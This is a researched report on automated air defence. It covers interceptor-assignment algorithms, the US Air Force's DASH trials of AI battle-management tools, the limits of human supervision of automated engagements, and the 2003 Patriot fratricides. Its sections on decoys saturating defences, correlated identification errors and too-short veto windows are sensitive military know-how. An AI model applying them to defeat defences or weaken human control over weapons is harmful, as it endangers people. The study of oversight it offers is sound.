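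The test used one two-dimensional simulation with ten interceptors, ten targets that flew straight, and three defended sites. The interceptors stopped every target, so the test did little to separate the methods. The Hungarian algorithm, mixed-integer programming and an auction method performed about as well.

The test was too easy to reveal an advantage for the language model. If each interceptor takes a different target, there are about 3.6 million ways to assign ten interceptors to ten targets, few enough for an ordinary computer to check every one. The model took one to two seconds per answer, during which a cruise missile flying at 250 metres per second covers up to half a kilometre. A newer model might plan better, but showing that would require a harder test.

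A classical solver needs someone to decide in advance how many points to give distance, speed and the importance of each site. A language model can accept such priorities in ordinary language, which might make them easier for a commander to express. The model could also misread them, and this experiment didn't test whether it would.

### Launchers that agree among themselves

The methods above usually need a central computer that has data on every weapon and target. An enemy can destroy that computer or jam its links. Distributed methods avoid this problem because the launchers, or the interceptors themselves, exchange messages to compute a shared plan.

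In the method of Mammadov and colleagues, each launcher calculates how much each of its possible shots would reduce the expected loss and sends these figures to the other launchers as bids. Every launcher then sorts the same list of bids, accepts the largest, and deletes any bid that involves the same weapon or target. It repeats this until the list is empty. In the next round the launchers bid again and may propose moving a weapon from one target to another.

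In the earlier example, the process runs as follows:

1. Interceptor 1 bids 8 for A and 5.6 for B, and interceptor 2 bids 7 for A and 0.8 for B. The bid of 8 wins. That deletes every other bid except interceptor 2's bid for B, which the launchers also accept. The expected loss is now 9.2.
2. Interceptor 2 offers to move to A, which would save 0.6. The loss falls to 8.6.
3. Interceptor 1 offers to move to B, which would save 3.2. The loss falls to 5.4.
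4. No single move would help any more, so the bidding ends.

The launchers reach the best plan here because they can undo an earlier choice, which a simple greedy rule can't do. This won't always work, because the process stops when no single move helps, even if moving two weapons at once would.

Mammadov and colleagues tested the method on 100 random problems with up to 30 targets, 15 launchers and 10 weapons per launcher. They compared it with two existing distributed methods, an auction called CBAA and a game-theory method called GRAPE. In most cases, their method needed one round of messages to reach a result that CBAA and GRAPE only approached after three to six rounds. In another 100 problems, small enough that every plan could be checked, it nearly matched the optimum after one or two rounds.

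The paper acknowledges that the comparison with CBAA gives the new method an unfair advantage, because CBAA can send only one weapon at each target. GRAPE is a fairer comparison. The test problems were also static, so no targets moved while the launchers were bidding.

None of the 2025 and 2026 papers described here tested its method with real interceptors or human crews, unlike the US Air Force's trials of AI battle management. Hong offers proofs and calculations, and Bertsimas and Paskov measure computing performance. Chen, Palmas, Autenrieb, Mammadov and their colleagues base their results on calculation or simulation alone.

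### What can make a good plan go wrong

If the numbers given to a planner are wrong, it can produce a plan that is optimal for those numbers but wrong for the actual attack. A faster computer would produce the same plan sooner without correcting the error.

Target values are the most obvious weak point, because no sensor can measure them. Someone has to decide how a power station compares with a barracks, and software has to predict which of them each missile will hit. In the example, the best plan fires interceptor 1 at B because B is worth 8. If B is actually worth 2, that plan leaves an expected loss of 3.6, while firing both interceptors at A would leave 2.6. Firing both at A becomes the better plan when B's value falls below about 3.4. A rough estimate is good enough if it falls on the same side of that threshold as the true value, but an operator looking at the finished plan wouldn't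 know where the threshold was.

A wrong identity can do more harm. The formula counts the destruction of any target as a gain, so if A is a friendly aircraft that the software has labelled as a missile, the best plan still gives interceptor 2 a 70 percent chance of shooting it down. Patriot's mistakes in Iraq in 2003 began with misclassified aircraft, and better assignment of interceptors would not have prevented them.

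An attacker can exploit the same weakness deliberately by using decoys. Suppose a defence has 20 interceptors, each with a kill probability of 0.8, and faces 10 real missiles and 10 identical-looking decoys. Hong's result implies that the defence can do no better in a single salvo than fire one interceptor at each object, so 2 real missiles get through on average. If it could recognise the decoys, it would fire two interceptors at each real missile, and an average of only 0.4 would get through. Only better identification, not better planning, would prevent this fivefold increase in leakage. Palmas modelled some misidentification, with simulated sensors that recognised a medium-sized explosive charge correctly only 40 percent of the time, but left decoys to future work.

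Coordination breaks down when launchers lose communications. If the two launchers in the example can't exchange messages, each takes its own best shot, so both fire at A and the loss goes back to 8.6. In the bidding method, each round waits for every launcher's bids, so one destroyed or jammed launcher could hold up the rest. A time limit would keep the process moving, but launchers that had received different bids might then form different plans and leave a target uncovered, each believing that another launcher was covering it. Sending more messages could help, but Mammadov and colleagues point out that radio transmissions can reveal a launcher's position.

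The last weakness is that a single error can affect every engagement. Norkin's formula multiplies the survival probabilities, which assumes that each shot succeeds or fails independently. The earlier figure of 96 percent for two interceptors that each hit 80 percent of the time depends on that assumption. If the 20 percent failure rate comes entirely from errors in the track that both interceptors follow, they will miss together, and the chance of stopping the target will stay at 80 percent.

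A single cause can also produce errors across a whole attack. Suppose 50 missiles arrive, and the defence has a 2 percent chance of dismissing each one as harmless. If the errors are independent, it ignores one missile on average, and it ignores five or more in only about one attack in 300. Now suppose one model identifies all 50, and its errors have a common cause, such as a new type of missile missing from its training data. The average could still be one missile per attack, but the defence would ignore all 50 in 2 percent of attacks and none in the rest.

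Human crews can share a mistake too, especially if they have had the same training or are looking at the same faulty track, but they are less likely to make exactly the same one at the same moment. With a shared model, adding launchers or running the planner twice provides no protection, because each copy starts from the same wrong identification. A separate sensor, or a model built from different data, has a better chance of catching the error. If an attacker discovers the flaw first, they can send only missiles that trigger it, and the 2 percent figure no longer applies.

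## What have tests of AI battle management shown?

Since April 2025, the US Air Force has tested AI planning tools with working military crews in a series of experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Each lasts about two weeks in Las Vegas. Software companies and a team of Air Force programmers write tools for one part of battle management. Air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons, then use the tools in a simulated conflict, and researchers compare the results with those of crews working unaided.

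Most of the simulated problems involve attacking an enemy or moving friendly aircraft, so DASH is only indirect evidence about air defence. But the crews have to match many weapons to many targets under time pressure and decide whether to trust a machine's answer.

### The first two rounds

In DASH 1, AI tools suggested what a crew could do about each object or unit in the scenario, such as striking an enemy target or refuelling a friendly plane. American and Canadian personnel worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports the Air Force's initial results, in which crews with AI made decisions seven times as fast and produced three times as many valid solutions. The colonel in charge said the machines made about as many errors as people.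 Since the crews used the tools second, some of the improvement may have come from practice.

DASH 2, in July 2025, came closest to weapon-target assignment. Six companies and the Air Force's own programmers built tools to find the best available weapon for an identified target. A DefenseScoop reporter watched part of the event and described it in *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. When an order to deal with a target came in, the software produced a ranked list of weapons, often with reasons for the ranking, and the battle manager chose one. The candidates included Army THAAD batteries and Navy destroyers, which some of the airmen had never learned to use. One airman said the job took about 10 minutes without the tools.

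The Air Force and one of its partners in the project later described the results rather differently. Henley wrote the official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, for the public affairs office of the wing that hosted the event. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team running DASH, gave his version to reporters in September 2025, and Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes him.

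| | Official account (Henley) | General Claude (Breaking Defense) |
|---|---|---|
| Time the software took | Under 10 seconds | About 8 seconds, against 16 minutes for people |
| Number of options | 30 times as many as human teams | 10 plans, against 3 from people |
| Quality | Accuracy "on par with human performance" | Plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" |

Both statements about quality can be true, because the official account compares the software with people, who also make unworkable plans, while Claude was judging whether the software's plans would work. The official account itself mentions a tool whose recommendations were valid only about 70 percent of the time, and says one change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 percent.

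At equal accuracy, software that produces 30 times as many options also produces 30 times as many bad ones, and these may be hard to spot. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of a plan that chose an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. To catch that, a battle manager would have to know how the weapon finds its target and check the weather. Claude blamed the two-week deadline, which left no time to build in proper checks, and expected later versions to do better.

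The speed figures don't agree either. Claude's times imply the software was 120 times as fast as the crew, or 400 times as fast per plan. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team running DASH, told DefenseScoop that recommendations came 16 times as fast. His figure may include time people spent reading and choosing, but none of these accounts defines what the Air Force timed.

### Whole plans in DASH 3

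Choosing a weapon is only part of a plan. A bomber may also need fuel, jamming support and a route around enemy defences. In September 2025, DASH 3 tested tools that assemble all of this into what the military calls a course of action. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain took part, again with six companies and one Air Force team. One of the problems, protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship, partly resembled air defence.

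Henley (2026) reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people typically took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and that 48 percent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The software was up to 90 percent faster, and 97 percent of the best tool's options were viable and valid. A 90 percent cut from 19 minutes would leave about two minutes, but Ohlund also says in the same account that the tools needed less than one.

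The comparison that produced the 97 to 48 lead put the people at a disadvantage in several ways. Ohlund explained most of them himself in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the operators' normal training and put the operators under stress. Most participants knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, satellites and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.

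The data were also unfamiliar, because everyone worked with unclassified approximations. Real command networks and weapon statistics are classified, and clearing new software to use them can take months. People and software received the same briefing, about 20 pages of orders and tables. Unlike the best software, the people forgot or misremembered parts of it under pressure.

This is a real advantage for the software, since tired people also face unfamiliar problems in war. But it provides little evidence of how the same tools would compare with a Patriot crew that has spent years learning one weapon and the threats it faces.

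The winning software also had a lot of human help. Its developers put all the data into a consistent format, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form the program could use. The 97 percent score therefore reflects both the program and this preparation. During an attack, nobody would have time to tidy up a contradictory report from an allied radar before the program read it.

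The 97 percent was the best result among several tools, while 48 percent was the figure for people in general, so the best crew may have done better than 48 percent and the average tool worse than 97. One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" that gave her crew a good starting point.

The DASH 3 simulation also could not fully include weather, which had caused the error in Claude's example. Staff instead announced weather effects, such as airfield closures, themselves. The high score is therefore not good evidence that the tools had stopped choosing infrared weapons on cloudy days.

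Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. The Air Force's scheme has 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out, and DASH 3 tested only one of them, generating courses of action.

### What a person can review

Two companies in DASH 2 each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. A commander who wanted to review one company's output as it appeared would have 0.6 seconds for each solution:

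3,600 seconds ÷ 6,000 solutions = 0.6 seconds per solution

That is too little time to check whether the weapon suits the weather. At a more realistic 10 seconds each, the commander could look at 360 solutions in the hour, or 6 percent of the 6,000. If 70 percent of the 6,000 were valid, 1,800 would be bad, and at 90 percent, 600 would still be bad.

Nobody would work this way in practice, because the software ranks its solutions. A commander might read only the top three of about 300 for each problem, which makes 60 solutions an hour and allows a minute for each. The ranking would then have ruled out 99 percent of the options before anyone saw them, and the commander would never know if the best one was in tenth place. If the software produced 600 options for each problem, the commander would still read only three.

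Extra output can still help because a larger search may turn up a better plan. Several DASH participants said the tools suggested ships or satellites they would not have considered. Commanders have more control if they can tell the software what to prefer and see why it ranks one option above another. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the DASH 2 tools could rank options by the commander's intent. A wrong priority would then affect every list the software produced, much as a wrong target value spoils an otherwise optimal assignment.

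Checking the plans also reduces the gain in speed. In Claude's example, people wrote three plans in 16 minutes and the software wrote ten in 8 seconds. If an officer needs a minute to check each plan, writing and checking all ten takes just over 10 minutes, which saves less than 6 minutes. At about 95 seconds per plan, the software saves no time. If the officer checks only the top three at a minute each, the process takes just over 3 minutes, about five times as fast as the human crew. That is a useful improvement, though far smaller than the 400-fold difference in writing speed per plan.

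An officer who accepted one plan for each of 20 problems without checking would let through 0.6 bad plans on average if the tool were right 97 percent of the time, and six if it were right 70 percent of the time. These figures assume that the top-ranked plan is no better than the others, which is probably pessimistic. They also count all bad plans equally, although misidentifying an airliner can kill its passengers, while choosing a weapon that can't see through cloud wastes a shot.

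In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund describes where he thinks this is heading. He uses "human on the loop" to mean that the computer makes the recommendations and sets their priority and order, while a person makes some final decisions. If each shot still needs approval, that person is in the loop by the definition used here. His description still shows how much the computer may have settled before the person is asked to decide.

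Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's battle management programmes, would rather give AI narrow tasks at first. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, he argues that people can then still sense what a result should look like and question one that seems wrong. This approach limits what the software can do and becomes harder to apply as the problem grows.

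Producing a high number of options can also become a goal in itself. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, warns against relying too heavily on numerical measures when planning operations with AI, and recalls the "body count" that American leaders used to judge progress in Vietnam. Six thousand solutions an hour is easy to report, but it would be more useful to know how often a commander using the tools noticed a bad plan and rejected it. The published DASH results do not include this.

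### The 2026 rounds

In May 2026 an Air Force experiment called MASH connected tools from the earlier rounds. One tool recommended what to do about a target, another ranked the weapons, and a third built the supporting plan. Different companies had written the tools, and government software passed data between them. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one assignment and could do five or six in that time with the tools. He was comparing the team's work with a week earlier, so practice may again explain part of the improvement.

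Linking tools makes accuracy more important, because one tool's mistake becomes part of the next tool's input. If each of the three tools is right 90 percent of the time, their errors are independent, and no later tool corrects an earlier one, all three will be right only 73 percent of the time. A person who sees only the finished plan would also find it harder to tell where the error began.

The Air Force has not released figures that could be used to test this. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that analysis was still under way and early trends resembled those of previous rounds. He mentioned faster decisions and more viable options, but gave no error rate.

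Another DASH followed in July 2026. A photo caption in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* describes its task as building tools that recommend actions against targets and quickly generate courses of action. According to Henley in the same article, the rules of engagement changed in some scenarios while the crews were working. This is a valuable test of human control because it checks whether the software follows a commander's new orders. Software recorded how each trial went, with and without the companies' tools. The article doesn't report how quickly the tools adapted to a new rule or how many of their plans broke it.

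### From planning to live interceptions

DASH tested planning, so no interceptors were launched and no radar had to find a real drone against the ground. A plan counted as viable if it looked workable to the people judging it, so 97 percent viability doesn't mean that a defence would stop 97 percent of an attack. Producing a plan in just under a minute is fast for a bomber mission, but the crew in the earlier example had only 50 seconds to make all its decisions about twenty missiles. The DASH 2 tools took under 10 seconds, so they could have fitted into that time.

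Most public accounts of live tests against several targets at once come from companies with a product to sell. Fortem Technologies announced in *Fortem’s AI-powered SkyDome® Neutralizes Drone Swarm With Zero Collateral Damage* (February 2026) that five of its interceptor drones had captured five incoming drones in a test. The company says one control system planned and coordinated all the interceptions with no human involvement, which it believes nobody had done before.

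If the claim is accurate, automatic coordination can work outside a simulator. But the test was small, with only 120 ways to send five interceptors at five different drones, and the drones flew preprogrammed routes. Catching all five also leaves a lot of uncertainty about the system's reliability. A system with an independent 55 percent chance of catching each drone would still catch all five in about one test in twenty.

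Epirus (2025) avoided the assignment problem by using Leonidas, a weapon that emits microwaves to disable electronics. The company reports that in August 2025 Leonidas disabled all 61 drones flown against it, including 49 with a single pulse. A person could approve that pulse with one decision, but they would need to be sure about everything in the beam, because a friendly drone among the 49 would probably be disabled too.

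The military has also tested ways to give operators more control after launch. The U.S. Army's *Army Air Defenders assess IonStrike interceptors to support Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative* notes that traditional interceptors usually need one operator per target and can't be recalled after launch. With IonStrike, an operator can abort the attack if the target turns out to be friendly. The test launcher holds four interceptors, and the unit is working with the manufacturer on one that holds twelve. An abort option is most useful if the operator has time to notice the mistake, and having more interceptors in the air leaves less time to monitor each one.

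Skapion, an Israeli-American company, says the system it presented on 14 October 2026 will attack more than 100 targets at once and stop over 97 percent of them, either autonomously or under a single operator. The Polish technology site Chip.pl found no publicly documented tests to support this. Skapion planned its first live firings for the weeks after the presentation, with up to 50 interceptors against small drones, and expected the system to be ready for service in the second half of 2027.

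Even a perfect result in those firings would leave the true success rate uncertain, because a system that succeeds 94 percent of the time would hit 50 out of 50 about once in twenty tries. The firings also can't show how the system would handle more than 100 targets, especially if the company doesn't launch all 50 interceptors together. Chip.pl calls for repeated tests with jamming, decoys and successive waves, which would be a better guide to performance in war.

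In the earlier table, the time for decisions about slow, low-flying drones was 350 seconds. If 100 of them arrived together, the single operator would have 3.5 seconds for each, or 1.1 seconds if the drones were jet-powered. However capable Skapion's interceptors are, the operator would mostly be approving targets in groups or watching the system choose them.

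## How many automated engagements can one person supervise?

When a human is on the loop, the system can fire without waiting for approval, but the supervisor must still divide limited attention among the engagements. Most research on how many machines one person can supervise concerns drones and ground robots.

### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of machines or tasks one person can supervise without performance falling. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, credit the measure to the computer scientists Olsen and Goodrich. In its simplest form:

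fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can run on its own before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time is how long a person must then attend to it. Suppose a patrol drone can fly alone for 50 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention. During those 50 seconds the person can attend to five other drones, so the fan-out is six. If each intervention took 5 seconds, the fan-out would be eleven.

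The formula assumes that the drones need help one at a time. If all six need help at the same moment, and each must get it within 20 seconds, the person can help only two. The limit is then the time available divided by the interaction time, and neglect time no longer matters. A saturation attack is designed to create this situation. *Dynamic Operator Overload* (Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues, 2014) adapts fan-out into a dynamic model for predicting workload, which suits a battle better than a fixed number.

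Even without an attack, machines have to wait while the operator deals with others or because the operator hasn't noticed that they need help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, included these delays when calculating how many machines one person can supervise. In their simulation of several drones, predicted capacity fell by up to 67 percent, which would reduce a capacity of six drones to two. Most of the delay came from operators losing situation awareness, which is an accurate picture of what is happening.

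Fan-out is also hard to apply to air defence because engagements don't have a typical neglect time. A correct engagement needs no attention between launch and impact, but a mistaken one needs it immediately, and the supervisor can't tell which is which without looking. Averaging neglect time across all engagements could therefore give a high fan-out even if the supervisor would miss a mistaken one.

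### Redirecting missiles in flight

In the experiment closest to air defence, 42 US Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 highly autonomous attack missiles in simulated flight. They had to redirect missiles to urgent targets while doing other tasks of varying difficulty. With 16 missiles, their performance fell significantly on three measures, and so did their situation awareness. Air traffic controllers show a similar decline when they manage 17 aircraft instead of 10 or 11.

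The results also suggested that performance drops once a person is busy more than about 70 percent of the time. In the patrol example, each drone takes up 10 seconds of every minute, so four drones keep the operator busy 67 percent of the time and five 83 percent. By this standard the practical limit is four, even though the formula gives six.

The experiment resembles air defence in its time pressure and in having many weapons in the air at once. But its operators were choosing new targets for missiles rather than judging whether the software had mistaken a friendly aircraft for a threat. Delay is also more serious in air defence, because a friendly crew can die if the operator vetoes an engagement too late, while a slow choice in the experiment might only waste a missile or miss a target.

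### One person and a hundred robots

Much larger numbers come from OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, to develop swarms for fighting in cities. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied two people who commanded a mixed swarm of small drones and ground vehicles during the programme's final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Some vehicles were real and others simulated. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset, launched plans prepared in advance, and gave orders such as surveying a particular building. The software could choose suitable vehicles, and each vehicle planned its own route.

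The researchers recorded heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise, and used these to estimate the commander's workload every five seconds. Over 12 shifts, about 3 percent of the estimates (377 of 12,181) reached the overload threshold. The researchers concluded that one person can supervise such a swarm, because the commanders could still complete their missions.

But the overload came in bursts. When important visitors came to watch, the team launched as many vehicles as it could, and 70 of the 432 estimates in the first 35 minutes (16 percent) reached the threshold. The longest continuous overload, 4 minutes and 15 seconds, came the next day while the commander struggled with network and software faults. A cruise missile flying at 250 metres per second would cover about 64 kilometres in that time.

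The number of vehicles mattered less to the commanders than how they had to control them. One felt "red lined" when they couldn't trust the software to choose vehicles and had to pick each one by hand. In one case this meant launching only simulated drones from an area that also contained real ones, where a mistake could have endangered the safety crew. The commander also described "flying blind" when position reports were at least half a minute out of date, which is as long as an interceptor's entire flight in the earlier air defence examples.

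The 3 percent figure has several limitations. Both commanders had helped to develop the system and normally used it for several hours a week. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers took visual workload from a model instead of measuring it, although watching the display was a large part of the job. Stress also seems to have raised some of the estimates.

Taranta and colleagues report that in the same exercise, one user on a second OFFSET team, led by the defence company Northrop Grumman, controlled a larger group of 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. The figure shows how many vehicles can carry out one person's orders, but not how many of their decisions that person could check.

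The robots' tasks also differed from air defence in ways that made supervision easier. A drone sent to survey the wrong building can come back, but nobody can undo the shooting down of an airliner. Most of the robots' tasks took minutes, and a ground vehicle that had finished could wait for new orders. Identification was also much easier, because DARPA marked buildings, hostile fighters and civilians with printed tags that a camera could read like a barcode. In air defence, identification errors are the main reason to have a supervisor, and Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system that made more of them might increase the commander's workload.

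The pattern of the workload probably does carry over. Workload rose when something broke, when many vehicles launched together, and when the commander had to deal with them one at a time. A supervisor of air defences could face all three in the same minute.

### What a veto requires

To stop a mistaken engagement, a person has to do four things:

1. notice that this engagement needs attention
2. understand what the system thinks the object is, and why
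3. judge whether the system is wrong
4. send the order to stop, early enough for it to take effect

Suppose these steps take 3, 4, 2 and 1 seconds, or 10 seconds in all. This total is optimistic for a doubtful track. If the supervisor has to radio a neighbouring unit to ask about an overdue jet, judging the track alone could take more than 10 seconds.

The veto window is the time between the first sign that the system is going to fire and the last moment a person can stop the shot from hitting. It closes at firing if the shot can't be called off afterwards, as with a shell from a gun. If the crew can abort an interceptor in flight, the window also includes most of that flight.

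The table shows how many engagements one supervisor could check in windows of different lengths if twenty began together. The windows are illustrative.

| Veto window | Checks at 10 seconds each | Checks at 5 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds, no abort after launch | 0 | 1 |
| 15 seconds, no abort after launch | 1 | 3 |
| 35 seconds, including 30 seconds of flight | 3 | 7 |

A supervisor who needs 10 seconds to check an engagement can't finish in a 5-second window, so any veto would be a guess. With 35 seconds, they can check three of the twenty. If one engagement is a mistake and nothing distinguishes it on the display, there is a 15 percent chance that it is among those three. At 5 seconds per check, the chance rises to 35 percent, assuming the faster check is just as good at revealing the error.

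These figures resemble the earlier ones for approving shots, because a careful veto requires much the same thinking as a careful approval. With a veto, however, engagements that the supervisor has no time to review go ahead. Putting a human on the loop therefore protects the defended site better than requiring approval when time runs out, but it puts anyone the software has misidentified at greater risk.

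### Long quiet watches

A supervisor must also be paying attention when the attack begins, possibly after many uneventful hours. Psychologists call such sustained attention vigilance. For *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) interviewed 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators for the US Army. They note that deployed operators typically work 12 to 24 hours at a time, and that more experienced soldiers recognised that people rely more on the automation as their vigilance fades.

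In an experiment with a long, mostly uneventful simulated mission, people supervising a network of unmanned vehicles also paid less attention as the hours passed. The best performers concentrated hard or found ways to keep switching between activities. Compared with a busier version of the task, some people did worse and others better, so boredom harms some people's performance more than others'. An air defence unit can't assume that the person on duty will cope well with boredom.

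Workload rises suddenly when the attack begins. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested sudden changes in swarm size with 34 people recruited online. Participants watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. In each clip one drone disappeared, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7.

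Small changes in the number of drones between clips had little effect on accuracy. Compared with when the number had stayed the same, participants generally reported the same workload or less after a small increase, and the same or more after a small decrease, as if some effort from the previous clip carried over. When the number changed by eight, this pattern disappeared, but accuracy fell after increases. Several participants described large increases as stressful or disorienting.

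Hunt and colleagues suggest increasing the number of drones gradually where possible. A defender doesn't have that choice, because the attacker sets the timing. But the test is weak evidence of how badly a trained crew would cope, because its participants were members of the public watching short clips, and real software could flag a missing drone automatically.

A supervisor who takes over must also abandon whatever they were doing. Wan, Scott and Cummings note in *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Mission Control Operations* (2007) that interruptions make people slower and more prone to error. The Patriot soldiers described a related problem called attentional tunnelling, in which an operator spends so long trying to understand one piece of information that they neglect everything else. The soldiers said a cluttered display and a hectic situation made it worse. A supervisor who spends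 30 seconds on one puzzling track may miss the veto window for all the others.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two common forms. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. For example, an air defence supervisor might overlook a missile that the software had classified as harmless. In an error of commission, a person follows a machine's incorrect instruction, as when a supervisor lets the software fire at a friendly aircraft.

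A supervisor can make such errors without being lazy. Suppose the software makes one mistaken engagement in every 1,000, and the supervisor recognises 90 percent of mistakes but also wrongly doubts 2 percent of correct engagements. Out of 1,000 engagements, the supervisor would veto about 21, and 20 of those vetoes would be wrong. Each wrong veto could let a real missile through. After a few of them, a sensible person would become reluctant to intervene, and would still be reluctant when the software made a serious mistake.

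Time pressure makes the problem worse because accepting the machine's answer is the quickest option. A supervisor on the loop accepts it by doing nothing.

Not all soldiers see automation bias as a major danger. Drzymala and colleagues asked the Patriot personnel to rank eight problems by how much each could harm a mission. On average, automation bias ranked second from last, and incomplete understanding of how the system works ranked first. Most of the soldiers believed training had taught them not to simply accept the machine's firing recommendations. The warrant officers who specialise in air defence tactics were more concerned about automation bias, though the groups were too small for a firm comparison.

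These are opinions, not measurements of how often people caught an error, and people who trust a machine too much may struggle to notice that they do. But the two problems are connected, because an operator who doesn't know how a radar fault changes the display has no reason to question what it shows. Accidents with Patriot and other systems provide stronger evidence of what can happen.

### Ways to stretch one person's attention

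One solution is to supervise groups instead of individual tracks. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey of earlier research, describes experiments in which workload stayed about the same as swarms grew, because people gave orders to the group. In OFFSET, too, the commanders coped best when the software chose the vehicles.

Groups work well when their members are alike. If twenty identical drones approach over the sea, one decision can cover them all. But if one of the twenty tracks is a friendly aircraft, vetoing the whole group may let nineteen drones through, and if the supervisor does nothing, the system fires at the aircraft. The supervisor must spot the aircraft and remove it from the group, the kind of individual selection that the OFFSET commanders found tedious and prone to error.

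Another approach is to show the supervisor only the exceptions. If the software flags two doubtful engagements out of twenty, checking both takes 20 seconds, which fits into a 35-second window. Cummings and Mitchell tested a version of this, in which a highly automated system ran by itself unless the operator intervened. This design should have removed most of the waiting, but allowing for lost situation awareness still cut predicted capacity by 36 percent. That loss is much smaller than 67 percent, but it would still reduce a fan-out of six to fewer than four.

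The system also has to recognise which engagements need the supervisor's attention. If it classifies a friendly jet as a missile with high confidence, it won't flag the engagement. In *GURU*, a paper from a company that builds automation for engineering and space operations, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's own confidence is not enough and that a separate check should be able to block its actions. In air defence, such a check might compare each engagement with flight plans or data from another sensor. It might then flag conflicts for the supervisor or apply rules that commanders set before the attack.

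Flagging more engagements doesn't always help, because alerts and interruptions add to the supervisor's workload. If the software flagged ten of the twenty engagements, the supervisor would still have time to check only three.

Better displays can shorten the time needed to notice and understand a problem. The OFFSET interface grouped vehicles by task, filtered out less important objects and used sounds to announce new threats. Adams and colleagues didn't compare it with an ordinary screen, so their results don't show how much these features helped. Hunt and colleagues cite earlier work in which summary displays such as heatmaps could reduce workload, but operators often still needed to see individual robots to diagnose faults. An air defence supervisor would also need to see individual aircraft to find one that had been misidentified.

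Adding a second supervisor had mixed results. In the last OFFSET shift, two commanders divided the town. One reported a lower workload and said he trusted his colleague to handle the other half. The other reported a higher workload, because he had to explain his actions and work out which of them had caused what near the boundary. Sensors recorded only the first commander, whose estimated workload never reached the overload threshold.

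Operators strongly support training, but there is little direct evidence that it helps them supervise automated engagements. Some of the Patriot soldiers said repeated exercises with many targets and interruptions reduce attentional tunnelling. Drzymala and colleagues propose seven changes, including teaching operators why the system behaves as it does and measuring supervisory skills separately from whether the crew hit the target. They based these on interviews and earlier research, and did not test whether the changes would improve performance. Vigilance is particularly hard to train because soldiers rarely sit through long watches before they deploy.

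An exercise could test all of these remedies by giving a crew a long quiet watch, then a sudden attack in which the software is set to make a few mistakes. The most useful measures would be the share of those mistakes the crew stopped in time and the number of correct engagements they wrongly stopped.

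## What has gone wrong when people supervised automated air defence?

Investigators have reconstructed a few accidents closely enough to show what the crews saw, believed and did. None of these crews faced a saturation attack. Most were dealing with one or two doubtful objects, and they still shot down the wrong aircraft.

### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

On 23 March 2003, days into the American-led invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery's software classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile. The rules allowed the battery to fire at such a missile in self-defence, and it did, killing both men aboard the jet.

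Sources disagree about how long the crew had. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's work on human factors, puts it at less than 10 seconds. *Machine Failing*, a study of how software contributes to military accidents, quotes a British inquiry that put it at about one minute. The two figures may start from different moments, such as the first radar contact and the software's warning. The careful check in the earlier veto example took 10 seconds, so the crew could have finished one in a minute but not in the time Hawley gives.

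A person probably approved the shot at the Tornado. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed an engagement against a misidentified track. They presumably mean the Tornado, because a later shot at an American jet was automatic.

After that loss, commanders apparently wanted a second look before the system fired. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no missile could leave until someone made a launcher ready. Little more than a week later, this safeguard failed:

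1. Patriot's radar produced a track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes it to electromagnetic interference. *Machine Failing* explains that Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could create such "ghost tracks".
2. The tactical director, who was running the battle from the battalion post, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare for a shot.
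3. The batteries were still in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired.
4. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor switched on its own seeker to look for the missile. It found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

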